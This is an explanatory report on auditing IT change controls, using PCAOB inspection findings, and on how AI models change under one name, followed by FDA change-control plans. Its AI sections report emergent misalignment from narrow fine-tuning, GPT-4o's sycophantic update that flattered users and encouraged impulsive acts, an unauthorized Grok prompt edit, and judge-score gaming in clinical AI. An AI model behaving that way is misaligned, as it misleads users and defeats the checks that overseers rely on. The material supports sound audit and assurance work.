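Every year, the PCAOB inspects firms that regularly audit more than 100 listed companies. It inspects most others at least once every three years. According to the PCAOB's description of its procedures, inspectors choose the audits without input from the firm. They generally use both risk-based and random selection, and they review only parts of each audit. They read the auditor's working papers and interview the team. If they still suspect a deficiency after talking to the firm, they describe it in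 a written comment form. The PCAOB considers the firm's reply before deciding what to publish.

Part I.A of the published report covers the most serious cases, in which the firm "had not obtained sufficient appropriate audit evidence to support its opinion" when it issued the opinion. The unsupported opinion may be on the accounts, on internal control, or both. Part I.B covers lesser breaches, and Part I.C covers possible breaches of the independence rules.

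A Part I.A finding doesn't show that the accounts were wrong. Suppose Averill's auditor relied on the invoice check all year without testing how Averill changes its software. The inspectors could fault the audit even if the check had blocked every inflated invoice. They usually couldn't find out whether it had, because they have the auditor's file and the company's public disclosures but no direct access to its managers or books.

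The lack of a finding also proves little, because the inspectors may not have looked at the invoice check, and the PCAOB warns that its reports give no assurance about work they don't mention.

### The warning in 2013

The PCAOB's *Staff Audit Practice Alert No. 11* (2013) warned auditors about repeated failures in audits of internal control. In the 2010 inspections of eight large firms, inspectors reviewed 309 audits that covered both the accounts and the controls. In 46 of them (15%), the auditor lacked enough evidence for the opinion on controls. In 39 of those, the auditor also lacked enough for the opinion on the accounts. The two failures often go together because auditors who rely on controls do less substantive testing.

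Some auditors had not tested the general controls behind the applications that produced important reports. Others had found weak general controls but done nothing about the effect on those reports. In some audits, the auditor had tested general controls, but the company's staff used customized queries that those controls didn't cover.

The alert also described auditors who tested controls three to six months before year-end and then only asked, in general terms, whether anything had changed. They did this even for high-risk controls, so they had little evidence that they knew about every change or that none had altered the control.

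The alert doesn't count the IT failures separately, so it shows only that IT failures serious enough to undermine the opinion on controls affected at most 46 of the 309 audits. The 15% figure doesn't measure how often auditors tested general controls badly.

### One change traced to the list

Ten years later, inspectors found similar gaps at Ernst & Young's US firm. PCAOB (2024), the report on the firm's 2023 inspection, identifies the audited companies only by letter and industry.

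Issuer D, a communications company, used several IT systems to record its revenue. For each system, someone at the company reviewed the changes to the live version. For two systems, the auditor did not test any control over whether the reviewer's list of changes was complete. For two others, the auditor only looked at evidence that the reviewer had traced a single change to the list.

The auditor probably reasoned that the reviewer checks every change, because the reviewer checks everything on the list and a known change was on it. But finding one change on the list isn't enough to show that the list includes every change. If 20 of Averill's 400 changes were missing from the list, tracing one change picked at random would miss the problem 95% of the time.

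### Approval without a look at the review

Issuer A was an information technology company. Its auditor tested a control in which staff reviewed and approved changes to a system that processed revenue and inventory, but did not evaluate what the reviewers did to decide that a change was ready for the live system.

The auditor seems to have reasoned that if somebody approved each change, none of the changes damaged the automated controls. Approval alone doesn't show that, as Averill's faulty discount change demonstrated. The 2013 alert had already warned that a manager's sign-off on a review is, by itself, little or no evidence that the review was effective.

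The auditor also relied on an automated control over the prices Issuer A used to record revenue, without testing the control's programming or getting enough other evidence that it worked. The auditor therefore had no baseline to carry forward, however good the change controls were.

Because of these gaps, the PCAOB concluded that the auditor's tests of the automated controls that depended on the system weren't sufficient either. Some inventory samples were also too small because the auditor had sized them on the assumption that the controls worked. Averill's auditor might similarly examine 25 purchases if it relies on the invoice check and 60 if it doesn't. If that reliance turns out to be unjustified, 25 purchases are too few, even if all of them are correct.

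Issuer A later disclosed a material weakness in its controls over sales incentives offered to customers, and Ernst & Young changed its opinion on the company's controls to adverse. The PCAOB does not link the weakness to software changes, so the revision does not prove that the original opinion was wrong because change controls were poorly tested.

Issuer E, a financial company, used automated tools in one of its controls over changes, and the auditor did not get enough evidence that the tools worked. A similar failure at Averill would be relying on the release pipeline to reject unapproved changes without checking its settings or trying to release an unapproved change. The PCAOB reported deficiencies only in the audit of internal control, so it did not fault the opinion on the accounts.

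### Trusting a report because it came from the system

Auditors often describe a system as "in scope" when they plan to test its general controls, and they may then mistakenly treat everything it produces as reliable. PCAOB's *Staff Update on 2024 Inspection Activities* (2025) gives the example of an audit team that tested no controls over the accuracy and completeness of certain reports because it relied on information that "originated from the system".

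If nobody has tested Averill's list of blocked invoices, the auditor has no baseline for it. Working general controls over the purchasing system that produces the list are then not enough to show that the list is complete.

The argument also holds only if the general controls cover the report. They don't cover the purchasing manager's editable query, so the auditor doesn't know about every change to it. The 2013 alert described the same problem with customized queries.

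PCAOB staff include this example among deficiencies they see often, but don't say how often. PCAOB's *Inspection Observations Related to Auditor Use of Data and Reports* (2024) gives a broader figure. In both 2021 and 2022, about 17% of comment forms concerned deficiencies in the auditor's testing of data and reports, mostly ones the company had produced. The data and reports included estimates of oil reserves and lists of pension members, so many of the failures may have had nothing to do with general controls. The 17% is a share of comment forms rather than audits, and not every comment form leads to a published finding.

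### Counting the IT findings

*Does "Catching Up" on Technology Affect the Effectiveness of Increased Regulation* (Jang, Kim and Gao, 2025) looked for IT-related deficiencies in the PCAOB's inspection reports for 2019 to 2024. These deficiencies included failures to test automated controls, data from the company's systems, and controls at service organizations.

According to the American Accounting Association's summary of the study, the share of audits by the Big Four (Deloitte, Ernst & Young, KPMG and PwC) with such a deficiency rose from 6.78% in 2019 to 11.74% in 2023, then fell in 2024. Other firms had higher rates throughout, peaking at 17.42% in 2022.

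These percentages represent fairly small numbers of audits. The PCAOB reviewed 57 PwC audits in 2023. If it reviewed about as many at each of the other three firms, 11.74% is roughly 27 audits. With a similar total in 2019, 6.78% would be 15 or 16.

The rise may mean that auditors fell behind as their clients' systems became more complex, which is how the association's summary interprets it. But inspectors might also have examined IT work more often, or chosen companies with more complicated systems. The study's count of published findings can't rule out these alternatives, because the reports don't list the audits in which inspectors examined IT work and found nothing wrong.

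The summary lists general controls among the common problems but gives no separate figure for them, so 11.74% isn't the share of Big Four audits in which the auditor tested change controls badly. Failing to test a service organization's data and failing to check a list of software changes would both count as IT-related. The study does show that problems with IT work kept appearing in inspection reports from 2019 to 2024.

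### The 2025 results

On 13 August 2026, the PCAOB published its 2025 inspection reports on the six largest firms. Findings had fallen sharply.

| Firm | Audits with Part I.A findings, 2024 inspections | Audits with Part I.A findings, 2025 inspections |
|---|---:|---:|
| Ernst & Young | 28% | 5% |
| PwC | 16% (10 of 64) | 9% (6 of 64) |
| Big Four together | 20% | 8% |
| BDO | 60% (18 of 30) | 34% (10 of 29) |
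| All six firms | 26% | 13% |

The BDO counts come from Accounting Today's *PCAOB inspection reports of largest audit firms show improvements*. *Big Four firms show significant improvement in PCAOB audit inspection results* (Flook, 2026) gives 2025 rates of 5% for Deloitte, 13% for KPMG and 33% for Grant Thornton.

These percentages cover every kind of serious deficiency, so BDO's 34% doesn't show that it tests general controls worse than PwC does. In the PCAOB's *2025 Inspection PricewaterhouseCoopers LLP* (2026), the six audits with findings involved matters such as convertible debt, oil reserves and revenue disclosures. The PCAOB doesn't describe a failure to test general controls in any of them.

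That is mildly encouraging, but the report doesn't give the number of audits in which inspectors looked at general controls. Suppose they did so in 20 audits and found no problems. Even if those 20 were a random sample, up to about 14% of PwC's audits could still have such problems, at 95% confidence.

The sample isn't random either. Inspectors chose 48 of the 64 PwC audits for their risk and 12 at random, and a special team that looks at emerging issues chose the other 4. The way audits are selected can make a large difference to the rate of findings. In the 2024 inspections, PCAOB staff expected Part I.A findings in about 37% of audits chosen for risk and 19% of those chosen at random. The year before, the two rates were almost the same, at 40% and 39%. The PCAOB cautions against treating its results as representative of a firm's audits or assuming they are comparable between firms and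 years.

### Better audits or softer inspections?

George Kramer, a lawyer who worked at the PCAOB for 12 years, doubts that better auditing explains the whole improvement. In *Are the Big Four Auditors’ PCAOB Inspection Results Too Good* (2026), on Columbia Law School's CLS Blue Sky Blog, he puts the odds that chance explains the Big Four's fall from 20% to 8% at 1 in 14,000, and the odds for Ernst & Young's fall at 1 in 6,000. An AI model made both calculations, and Kramer checked them.

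Luck alone would rarely produce such a large fall, which is a good reason to reject it as the explanation. But the odds don't show whether the cause was better auditing, easier selections or more lenient inspectors. PwC's fall from 10 audits to 6, however, could easily be luck, since a drop at least that large would happen about one time in five with no real change.

Kramer bases his suspicion of the inspectors on other evidence. The SEC had replaced almost the entire PCAOB board and cut its budget. The Big Four's rate had been 26% in both 2022 and 2023. He estimates that the earlier trend would have brought it to 14% or 17% in 2025, though the 14% comes from a line through two points. The PCAOB had published a staff study of the previous year's improvement but issued nothing similar this time.

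Kramer also points to the dates on the reports. The previous year, all the Big Four reports had the same date. This time, Deloitte's and KPMG's were dated 21 May, PwC's 12 June and Ernst & Young's 22 July. Kramer suspects that firms objected to draft findings and that the board, or possibly the SEC, removed some of them, though he admits this is speculation.

The reports' dates are weak evidence, because Deloitte's report was among the first and Ernst & Young's was the last, yet both firms had a 5% rate. PwC's report shows the same split between risk-based, random and special-team selections in 2024 and 2025, so a shift toward random selection can't explain its lower rate, though inspectors may have judged risk differently.

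Signs of improvement also appeared before the new board members arrived in February 2026. In September 2025, the acting chair, George Botic, told a meeting that early results showed lower rates at the six firms, and he credited the firms' own efforts (Ho, 2025, *Preliminary inspection results show improvement for large audit firms this year*). But the inspections were unfinished, and the board could still have removed findings later.

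Comparing the draft and final reports could help settle the matter, but the drafts are confidential by law. PwC's published report has redactions in the firm's response to the draft. The PCAOB routinely allows such redactions when a response concerns a point the PCAOB later dropped or corrected, so they don't show whether it removed a serious finding.

Kramer suggests that audit committees ask their auditors what changed between the draft and the final report. Averill's committee could ask specifically about general controls. It would want to know if the draft had criticized the auditor for not checking lists of software changes, whatever the final percentage was.

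### One restatement in 312 audits

The Center for Audit Quality, which represents auditors of listed companies, defends the results. Its *PCAOB Inspection Reports* (2026) stresses that findings rarely lead to restatements, and that only one of the 312 audits the PCAOB reviewed at the six firms in 2025 resulted in one. It also describes deficiencies as "declining 13%", but by its own figures the rate halved from 26% to 13%, a fall of 13 percentage points.

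Even the one restatement may not have resulted from an inspection. The PwC report describes a company that restated its accounts because it had misclassified convertible debt, and says the restatement was unrelated to the PCAOB's review. If this is the restatement the Center counted, it was unrelated to general controls too.

The count is evidence that a finding doesn't always mean the accounts are false, but it doesn't show that auditors tested general controls well. If Averill's auditor never checked the list of changes but the invoice check kept working, Averill would have nothing to restate. If the invoice check had failed, the inspectors might not have found out, because they couldn't run an invoice through Averill's system.

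### Inspecting the firm instead of the audit

Future figures may be harder to compare with these. According to Accounting Today, the new board plans to inspect a firm's overall system of quality control instead of looking for deficiencies in individual audits. In August 2026, the PCAOB released discussion materials on a "QC-informed" approach (PCAOB, 2026), a term that does not rule out some reviews of individual audits.

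The PCAOB would then make the same kind of inference as the auditors it inspects. It would test how an audit firm trains, supervises and checks its staff, and infer that the firm's audits are sound.

Suppose the firm requires an IT specialist to review every test of change controls. The PCAOB could confirm that the firm has this rule and that specialists sign the files. But the specialist on Averill's audit might sign without noticing that nobody had compared the tickets with the release log. An inspector would still have to open the Averill file to find that out.

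## What counts as a version of an AI model

An auditor who carries a test forward has to know whether the system they tested has changed. For Averill's invoice check, the auditor can record the program and its settings. But Averill also pays an AI provider to read scanned invoices. For that service, the auditor may have only a model name, which can stay the same even when the provider makes a change that affects the answers.

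A model's weights are the numbers, often billions, that training adjusts and that the software uses to calculate each answer. A model version consists of fixed weights together with the instructions, filters and serving settings that shape the answers. Vadlamani, Srinivasan and Parthasarathy (2026), in *Towards Auditing AI Systems in the Wild*, point out that AI systems rarely consist of a single model, and that failures can come from other parts of the system or from how the parts fit together.

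### What can change under one name

| Component | Who can change it | Record it should leave | What a customer can see |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weights | The developer, by further training | Training run, new weights file, test results | A new name if the customer uses a fixed version, perhaps nothing otherwise |
| System instructions (text the model receives before each conversation) | The developer's staff, and customers who add their own | Version history of the text | The text, if the developer publishes it |
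| Safety filters | The developer or the company hosting the model | Release log, settings history | Sometimes an announcement, otherwise only a change in what the service blocks |
| Connected tools, such as a search engine | The developer, the customer or the tool's owner | The tool's release log, possibly at another company | Which tools the customer has connected, but seldom changes inside them |
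| Routing between models or servers | The developer or host | Routing settings, log of which server answered | At best the model's name in the response |
| Default settings, such as how long the model reasons | The developer, though customers can often choose their own value | Settings history | Documentation or a notice on the screen |
| Serving software | The developer, the host and their suppliers | Release log, versions of purchased software | Usually nothing except different answers |

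Even a model's weights can change while its name stays the same. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the company released five major updates to GPT-4o in ChatGPT in about a year, each with new training. Some providers also offer aliases, general names that they reassign to newer models over time. To avoid this, a customer can use a pinned name, which is supposed to stay with one version.

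A pinned model name guarantees less than customers might expect. In the single-author preprint *Auditing a Moving Target*, Facchini (2026) examined the public documents of five AI providers and one hosting company. Four of the six offered pinned names, but only Anthropic promised without restrictions that the model would stay the same, and that promise excluded infrastructure, routing, safety filters and default settings. On 1 July 2026, for example, Anthropic redeployed its Fable 5 model with a new safety filter and unchanged weights. According to its documents, OpenAI changes its infrastructure settings a few times a year, which can alter the same model's output.

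A model name can also stay in use after the provider replaces the model behind it. On 8 October 2026, Google began sending requests for gemini-3.7-flash to gemini-3.8-flash. It announced the change in its changelog, so customers who looked only at the model's answers would have had no notice. Badagi, Sen and colleagues (2026), in *AI Assurance*, warn that one provider update can silently change behavior across every prompt in a customer's application.

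Customers can read some system instructions. Simon Willison (2026), a software developer who writes about AI, wrote that Anthropic is the only major AI lab to publish them for its chat products, and that its archive goes back to July 2024. xAI, Elon Musk's AI company, also posts the instructions for its chatbot Grok on GitHub. Customers could not learn about a new filter or a routing change from either collection.

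### Why a change to weights is hard to trace

Averill's auditor compared the old and new code and saw that rewording an error message had not changed the invoice check. Comparing two sets of model weights can't show this, because millions of numbers may have changed slightly and none is labeled with what it affects, such as "delivery charges".

A toy model with three weights, *a*, *b* and *c*, shows the difficulty. Its score for reading delivery charges is *a* + *b*, and its score for reading euro amounts is *b* + *c*. The developer trains it on delivery charges until the first score rises by 0.2, which adds 0.1 to *a* and 0.1 to *b*. The euro score also rises by 0.1 because it includes *b*, although the training data contained no euro invoices.

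Real models share weights in the same way on a far larger scale. If *L* is the error that training tries to reduce and *s* is a score on some other task, one small training step changes that score by about

Δ*s* ≈ −*η* (∇*s* · ∇*L*),

where *η* is the size of the step, and ∇*s* and ∇*L* list how sensitive the score and the error are to each weight. The change is zero only if the two lists have no overall overlap. To show that training left a property untouched, a developer would need to establish this for every input that matters, across thousands of steps. It's easier to test the property again.

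Ordinary programs share code too, and Averill's currency routine showed how that can mislead an auditor. But the auditor could list the shared routines and compare them. In a model, almost any weight may affect almost any answer, so the auditor has no short list of weights to compare.

### Narrow training with broad effects

Fine-tuning, which means training an existing model further on a smaller set of examples, can change the model's behavior on subjects those examples don't cover. In 2025, researchers fine-tuned models on computer code with security holes, and the models began to misbehave on subjects unrelated to code, an effect the researchers called emergent misalignment. *Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace* (2026) recounts that this broad effect largely disappeared when the researchers presented the same code as material for a security course.

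That comparison shows how hard it can be to assess a change in advance. The results differed because of the wording around the code, but a reviewer who looked only at the code would find the same security holes in both sets of training data and might predict the same result.

The change to the weights doesn't have to be large either. *Not All Misalignment Is Alike* (2026) reports the effect across model families and sizes, and with fine-tuning methods as slight as a single rank-1 adapter. An adapter is an add-on that alters the weights without replacing them. For a grid of 4,000 by 4,000 weights, a rank-1 adapter describes changes to all 16 million with 8,000 numbers. The developer can therefore know exactly what changed in the model without knowing which behavior changed with it. *Character as a Latent Variable in Large Language Models* (2026) reports that the harmful examples can also be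 a small part of the training data.

Researchers have begun to find out how the effect spreads. *Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace* identified a pattern of internal activity that four unrelated subjects shared and that the model already had before fine-tuning. Removing this pattern from the model's internal calculations throughout fine-tuning reduced broad misalignment from 27.7% to zero, and adding it to a model that had not been fine-tuned produced misalignment of up to 45.4%. But removing it from the weight updates only reduced the rate to 26.6%.

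If this result holds up, developers may one day be able to monitor training for some known kinds of harm. The result is less promising for an auditor who wants to inspect the weight changes afterwards, since filtering those changes did not prevent the problem.

Both the explanation and the measurement are still in dispute. *Not All Misalignment Is Alike* cites work in which the rate of misalignment shifted substantially when researchers scored identical answers with a different judge or threshold. The usual measure also doesn't distinguish misalignment from a general loss of ability. The experiments do show that a developer can't rule out a change in unrelated behavior just because the training data was about something else. But most of them used deliberately bad examples, so they don't show how often an ordinary update causes such a change.

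### Better overall, worse on some questions

An update can also improve a model's average accuracy while introducing errors on questions the old model answered correctly. Researchers call these errors negative flips. The negative flip rate is the share of the old model's correct answers that the new model gets wrong.

Suppose Averill keeps 1,000 old invoices with known totals. The old model reads 900 correctly and the new one reads 930, so accuracy rises from 90% to 93%. But the new model may have fixed 60 of the old mistakes and made 30 new ones. Its negative flip rate is then 30/900, or 3.3%. If all 30 are invoices with delivery charges, the new model is making a systematic error that can't be seen from its overall accuracy.

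A developer who could predict which answers will flip would need to recheck only those. *No Universal Signal Predicts Sample-Level LLM Regression under Version Updates* (2026) looked for predictive signs in models' behavior on mathematics and programming problems and found none that worked everywhere. The developer can still run old test questions on the new model, but this finds flips only among the saved questions.

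Training methods can reduce the number of flips. *Mitigating Negative Flips via Margin Preserving Training* (2025) reduced them in image classifiers, programs that sort pictures into categories, by preserving how strongly the model favored the old categories. Overall accuracy held steady or improved, though the researchers warn that such an adjustment can make a model worse at learning new categories. Fewer flips would make an old test result a better guide to a new model, but an auditor still couldn't tell from the lower number which of the tested answers had stayed the same.

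### The same audit, a year later

Commercial AI models can change while keeping the same name. Chen, Zaharia and Zou tested GPT-4 on the same kinds of questions in March and June 2023 and found large differences in how it handled mathematics, sensitive questions and code. OpenAI had not disclosed when or how it updated the model.

Facchini asked how such changes affect an audit that people already rely on. Models from five providers read a startup pitch and decided whether to invest and how much. Within each comparison, the pitch stayed the same except for the founder's name and university. The names indicated gender and one of six origins, and the universities were either elite (Harvard, Oxford and Tsinghua) or less prestigious ones in the same three countries. Each test of a model on one pitch repeated the 216 combinations 25 times, for 5,400 calls. Facchini made 248,400 calls in all, in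 September 2025, September 2026 and October 2026.

Of the four models in the first round, only OpenAI's gpt-4.1-2025-04-14 was still available under its 2025 identifier a year later. Google and Mistral had retired theirs, and the hosting company Together AI had withdrawn DeepSeek's from the service that Facchini used.

The surviving model showed a significantly different pattern of bias on identical prompts. Facchini measured each effect as the difference between two groups' average investments, divided by the spread of the amounts. The premium for an elite university fell from 0.47 to 0.37, or from about €17,000 to €13,000. The premium for French names over white American ones fell from 0.30 to zero. If nothing had changed, differences this large across the nine effects together would have arisen about 0.5% of the time.

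The evidence for any one effect is weaker. No single change passed the strictest test, which treats the 36 founder names, rather than the thousands of calls, as the independent observations. For five of the nine effects, including the elite premium, Facchini could rule out a change as large as 0.20. A repeat five weeks later gave an elite premium of 0.38, almost the same as in September, so ordinary variation between runs probably doesn't explain the whole drop. For three other effects, the change over the year was not much bigger than the change over five weeks.

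Facchini also compared each of the four original models with its successor.

| Provider | Elite premium, original | Elite premium, successor | Same measure divided by the spread |
|---|---:|---:|---|
| OpenAI | €12,966 | €24,987 | 0.37, then 0.34 |
| Google | €32,141 | €21,051 | 0.42, then 0.41 |
| DeepSeek | €31,421 | €75,055 | 0.24, then 0.77 |
| Mistral | €24,084 | €19,691 | 0.23, then 0.51 |

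Every successor kept the bias, but in all four pairs the nine effects taken together differed from the original's. The bias changed form most at DeepSeek. Among founders who received money, the elite premium fell from about €30,000 to €9,000, but the gap in the share of founders funded grew from 7 to 33 percentage points. An auditor who checked only the amounts paid to funded founders would have reported an improvement.

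Whether a bias grew can also depend on the measure. Mistral's premium shrank slightly in euros, but it more than doubled relative to the spread of the amounts, because the new model's amounts varied much less. Only DeepSeek's change in the elite premium remained statistically significant after correction for the number of comparisons. Only the OpenAI models ran on the same day, so the other three comparisons mix a change of model with a year of other changes.

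The direction of the bias was stable. All 16 tests on the original pitch showed an elite premium. In October, Facchini tried six models on six pitches and found a clear premium in 33 of the 36 combinations. The three exceptions all came from OpenAI's newer model. Facchini therefore argues that the whole class of models has the bias, but that an audit result applies only to the model tested, on the date it was tested.

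The study has weaknesses. In 2025, Facchini's software didn't store the name of the model that answered, so Facchini identified it from the program that sent the requests. Facchini can't tell whether OpenAI changed how it served the model or replaced it. Facchini also wrote the main hypotheses for the year-on-year comparisons after seeing the data. Claude's elite premium rose from 0.71 to 0.88 in five weeks under an unchanged name, but with only one repeat, Facchini can't say whether the change was lasting or noise. The experiment covers a single task, and Facchini doesn't claim that an elite premium is unfair.

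The providers' documents set different notice periods for retiring a model. Google stated none for its stable models, Anthropic promised 60 days, and OpenAI and Mistral promised six months. Both then gave only three months' notice, OpenAI for gpt-4.1 and Mistral for the model in the study. OpenAI's policy allows shorter notice for safety or compliance reasons, but the company gave no reason. None of the contracts that Facchini read guarantees that a particular model will stay stable or that the provider will announce changes to it.

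One person coded these documents with help from an AI model. Enterprise contracts may offer more. Facchini proposes re-audits triggered by changes to the model, but a customer can't act on an unannounced change. Companies that run a model on their own computers, from weights they hold, don't have this problem.

### An unapproved edit to Grok

On 14 May 2025, Grok began bringing up claims of a "white genocide" in South Africa in reply to unrelated questions on the social network X. One user asked how often HBO had renamed its streaming service, according to Engadget's *Grok kept talking about 'white genocide' due to an 'unauthorized modification'*.

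In a statement that VentureBeat reproduced, xAI said that someone had modified Grok's instructions without authorization at about 3:15 a.m., directing it to give a specific response on a political topic. The person had bypassed the company's review process for such changes. The change required no training or new weights.

It was the second such edit that year. In February, Grok briefly ignored sources that accused Musk and Donald Trump of spreading misinformation, and an xAI co-founder blamed an employee who had pushed through an unapproved change. After the May incident, xAI promised to add checks to prevent employees from changing the instructions without review, have a team watch for bad answers 24 hours a day, and publish the instructions.

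Two months later, the public copies proved incomplete. xAI blamed a series of antisemitic answers partly on a sentence in Grok's instructions, but Willison noted that the sentence didn't appear in the published history. Staff were copying the instructions to GitHub by hand. As with Averill's 20 releases without tickets, an auditor would have to start from the live system rather than the published copies.

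### An approved update with a missing test

OpenAI followed its process when it updated GPT-4o in April 2025. The updated model flattered users, reinforced their doubts and anger, and encouraged impulsive actions. OpenAI released the update on 24 and 25 April and began withdrawing it on the 28th.

Before the release, OpenAI ran automated tests, asked experienced staff to try the model, and gave it to a small number of users. The automated tests looked good and the users liked the model. Some of the staff felt that something was slightly off, but the company had no release test for excessive agreeableness, and the tests that could block a release mostly concerned direct harm by malicious users. OpenAI released the model and later called this the wrong decision.

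OpenAI, like Averill with its discount change, approved the update without testing for the fault it contained, though this fault was harder to anticipate. The update combined several changes that had each looked beneficial alone, including a new training signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. OpenAI's early assessment was that the changes had together weakened the main training signal, which had been limiting the flattery.

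The repair shows that one model name can refer to several configurations. Late on Sunday, OpenAI edited the system instructions to reduce the problem, and on Monday it started restoring the earlier model, which took about 24 hours. Within five days, users of "GPT-4o" could have received the old model, the new one, or the new one with different instructions. OpenAI hadn't announced the update in advance because it expected the effects to be subtle. It has since promised to announce even subtle updates and to treat behavior problems as grounds for blocking a release.

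### Faults outside the model

Between August and early September 2025, three faults in the systems serving Anthropic's Claude models caused some users to get worse answers. Anthropic's *A postmortem of three recent issues* (2025) attributes the decline to infrastructure alone, so these faults were changes outside the model.

The first fault began on 5 August and sent some requests for Claude Sonnet 4 to servers set up for much longer texts. It affected 0.8% of requests until 29 August, when a routine change to how Anthropic spread traffic between servers made it worse. In the worst hour, on 31 August, 16% of requests went to the wrong servers. During this period, about 30% of people who used Claude Code, Anthropic's programming tool, had at least one message misrouted.

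On 25 August, a wrong setting caused some models to insert Thai or Chinese characters into English answers. In the same week, engineers rewrote the software that picks each next word and removed an old workaround because they thought they had fixed the underlying fault. The workaround had also been preventing the effects of a second fault, in a supplier's compiler, so without it the software sometimes discarded the most probable word. Whether the fault appeared depended on how the servers grouped requests, and even on whether debugging tools were running.

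As at Knight Capital, a release had set off an old fault. Comparing the weights before and after would have revealed nothing. An auditor would have needed the release logs for the routing and serving software, and would have had to recognize that a "routine" traffic change was relevant.

Ordinary testing can also miss a fault this rare. If the fault affects 0.8% of requests independently, a test of 100 requests has a 55% chance of including at least one affected request. Even then, one poor answer in 100 is easy to mistake for normal variation. Anthropic acknowledged that its evaluations had missed the decline, partly because Claude often recovers from isolated mistakes. Its privacy rules also limited engineers' access to the conversations users complained about. The company has since promised to run quality tests continuously on the live systems.

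### Claude Code in 2026

Similar problems returned the next spring. Anthropic's *An update on recent Claude Code quality reports* traces users' complaints to three changes in the product around the model:

- On 4 March, Anthropic lowered the default reasoning effort from high to medium to shorten delays. It told users on screen and reversed the change on 7 April.
- On 26 March, it released a change meant to clear old reasoning once from sessions that had been idle for an hour. A bug cleared it again at every turn, so Claude forgot why it was doing things. Anthropic fixed this on 10 April.
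- On 16 April, it added an instruction limiting the length of Claude's messages, and removed it on 20 April after finding that it had made the coding worse.

Reading a change to a model's instructions is not enough to know its effect. The third change was a short, readable instruction, and Anthropic had tested it for weeks without seeing a decline. A broader set of tests later included one on which the instruction lowered performance by 3%.

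The bug had passed human and automated code reviews and several kinds of test. Staff also missed it in their own use, partly because they were using different builds from the public (InfoQ, 2026). One user, Stella Laurenzo, analyzed 6,852 of her own session files and found that Claude had shifted from researching a problem first toward editing code right away. Anthropic's account describes similar symptoms but doesn't confirm everything in her analysis.

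Anthropic now plans to run broad tests on each model whenever it changes Claude Code's system instructions, and to gradually release changes that might reduce quality. It has also built tools that make changes to the instructions easier to review and audit.

None of the three changes affected the API, the interface through which other companies' software calls the model. An auditor who tested Opus 4.6 through the API in late March would have found it working normally, while people using the same model in Claude Code were getting worse results.

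## Rules for products that change after approval

Makers of cars and medical devices also change their software after testing. An auditor who relies on benchmarking has to retest a control once a change alters it, but some regulators let a maker alter an approved function without a new approval if the maker follows a plan or passes certain tests.

### Approving a change before anyone makes it

In the United States, the maker of a medical device generally must submit a new application to the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) before making a change that could significantly affect the device's safety or effectiveness. This is slow for AI software that improves with each new batch of data, so Congress added an alternative in December 2022. Under *§ 360e–4* of the U.S. Code, the FDA can approve a predetermined change control plan along with the device, and the maker needs no new application for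 changes consistent with the plan.

FDA's *Marketing Submission Recommendations for a Predetermined Change Control Plan* (2024) describes what such a plan should contain. The guidance isn't binding, and the FDA reissued it in August 2025 with the same three parts:

- The description of modifications lists the specific changes the maker intends to make.
- The modification protocol sets out the data, the retraining method, the tests with their acceptance limits, and how the maker will release the change and tell users.
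- The impact assessment covers the benefits and risks of each change, and of all the changes together.

One of the FDA's hypothetical examples is software that monitors intensive care patients and sounds an alarm when one becomes unstable. The maker plans to retrain it to reduce false alarms without missing many more real emergencies. The FDA leaves the numbers blank, so say the original device catches 95% of emergencies and the plan allows a loss of at most 2 percentage points.

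The FDA reviews this plan once. For each change, the maker retrains the model and tests it on data kept separate from the training data. If the new version catches 94% of emergencies and gives fewer false alarms, and the sample is large enough to support both figures, the maker can release it. If the new version catches 92%, the maker records the failure and does not release it.

The maker has to compare each new version with the original device as well as with the latest version, because small losses could otherwise add up. If every update lost 1.5 points compared with the one before, each would pass a 2-point limit, but after five updates the device would catch only 87.5% of emergencies. The second update would already fail the comparison with the original, because its rate of 92% is 3 points lower.

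Congress dealt with a similar problem in the statute. Many makers get a device cleared by showing that it is substantially equivalent to one already on the market. They must compare the new device with the version of the older one that the FDA reviewed, not a later version changed under a plan.

A maker can also get a bad model through the test by trying repeatedly. If a model that misses too many emergencies has a 5% chance of passing by luck, and the maker tests ten such models, each on fresh data, there is about a 40% chance that at least one will pass. The recorded failures would show an inspector how many models failed before one passed.

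### When the plan no longer covers the change

The FDA's examples also show which changes a plan doesn't cover. In one, the retrained alarm turns out to predict emergencies before they begin. This could be valuable, but the plan contains no tests for predictions, so the maker needs a new submission before selling the device for that purpose.

In another example, a maker of software that recommends ventilator settings carries out a change listed in its plan. It can't use the planned reference standard (the answers it treats as correct when scoring the model), so it uses a different one. This maker also needs a new submission, even if the new model is better than the old one, because it has not produced the evidence that the FDA agreed to accept.

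If a maker departs from its plan, the device is generally "adulterated and misbranded" under US law, and the FDA can seize it. For devices that need premarket approval, the most demanding route to market, the FDA must refuse the plan if the maker's production methods and controls break the agency's quality rules. A maker with a good quality system must still do the tests.

The FDA does not run those tests itself, and it does not intend to review changes again if the manufacturer makes them properly under a plan. It depends on the manufacturer to keep the test data separate and report the results honestly.

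### Few devices have a plan

At least one company has used a plan for a real update. *Paired Validation of a Multimodal Vision-Transformer System* describes a new version of Fibresolve, software that helps doctors diagnose a disease that scars the lungs. The new version had to meet the same limits as the original for overall sensitivity (how often it correctly detects the disease) and specificity (how often it correctly rules the disease out). The company tested the new version on patients whose data was not in the training set, and checked that it did no worse than the previous version in patient subgroups.

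Most makers of AI-enabled medical devices don't have a predetermined change control plan (PCCP). *Machine Learning-Enabled Medical Devices Authorized by the US Food and Drug Administration* found that 28 of the 168 AI devices authorized in 2024, or 17%, had one. According to RAPS's *Study finds low PCCP utilization among AI-enabled devices*, a research letter covering 2023 to 2025 also found that most makers had no plan, and called this a "missed opportunity".

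There are several possible reasons. The FDA published its final guidance only in December 2024, so many of these makers had applied before it came out. Some may not intend to change their devices much. Others may find it hard to describe changes years ahead, since the FDA wants a limited number of specific changes that the maker can test. Neither count shows how many plans makers have used, or whether devices changed under a plan work as well as those that went through a new submission.

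A plan could be even harder to write for generative AI, which can produce a different answer each time. *When evaluation becomes intervention in clinical AI* (2026) reports that an FDA discussion paper suggests makers could rerun benchmarks on modified devices. But some developers now choose an update by the scores one language model gives to another's answers, and the FDA's paper doesn't say what evidence such an update needs. *When evaluation becomes intervention in clinical AI* proposes an independent clinical evaluation, which seems sensible because a model trained to raise the judge's scores may do so without helping patients.

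### Planned changes under the EU AI Act

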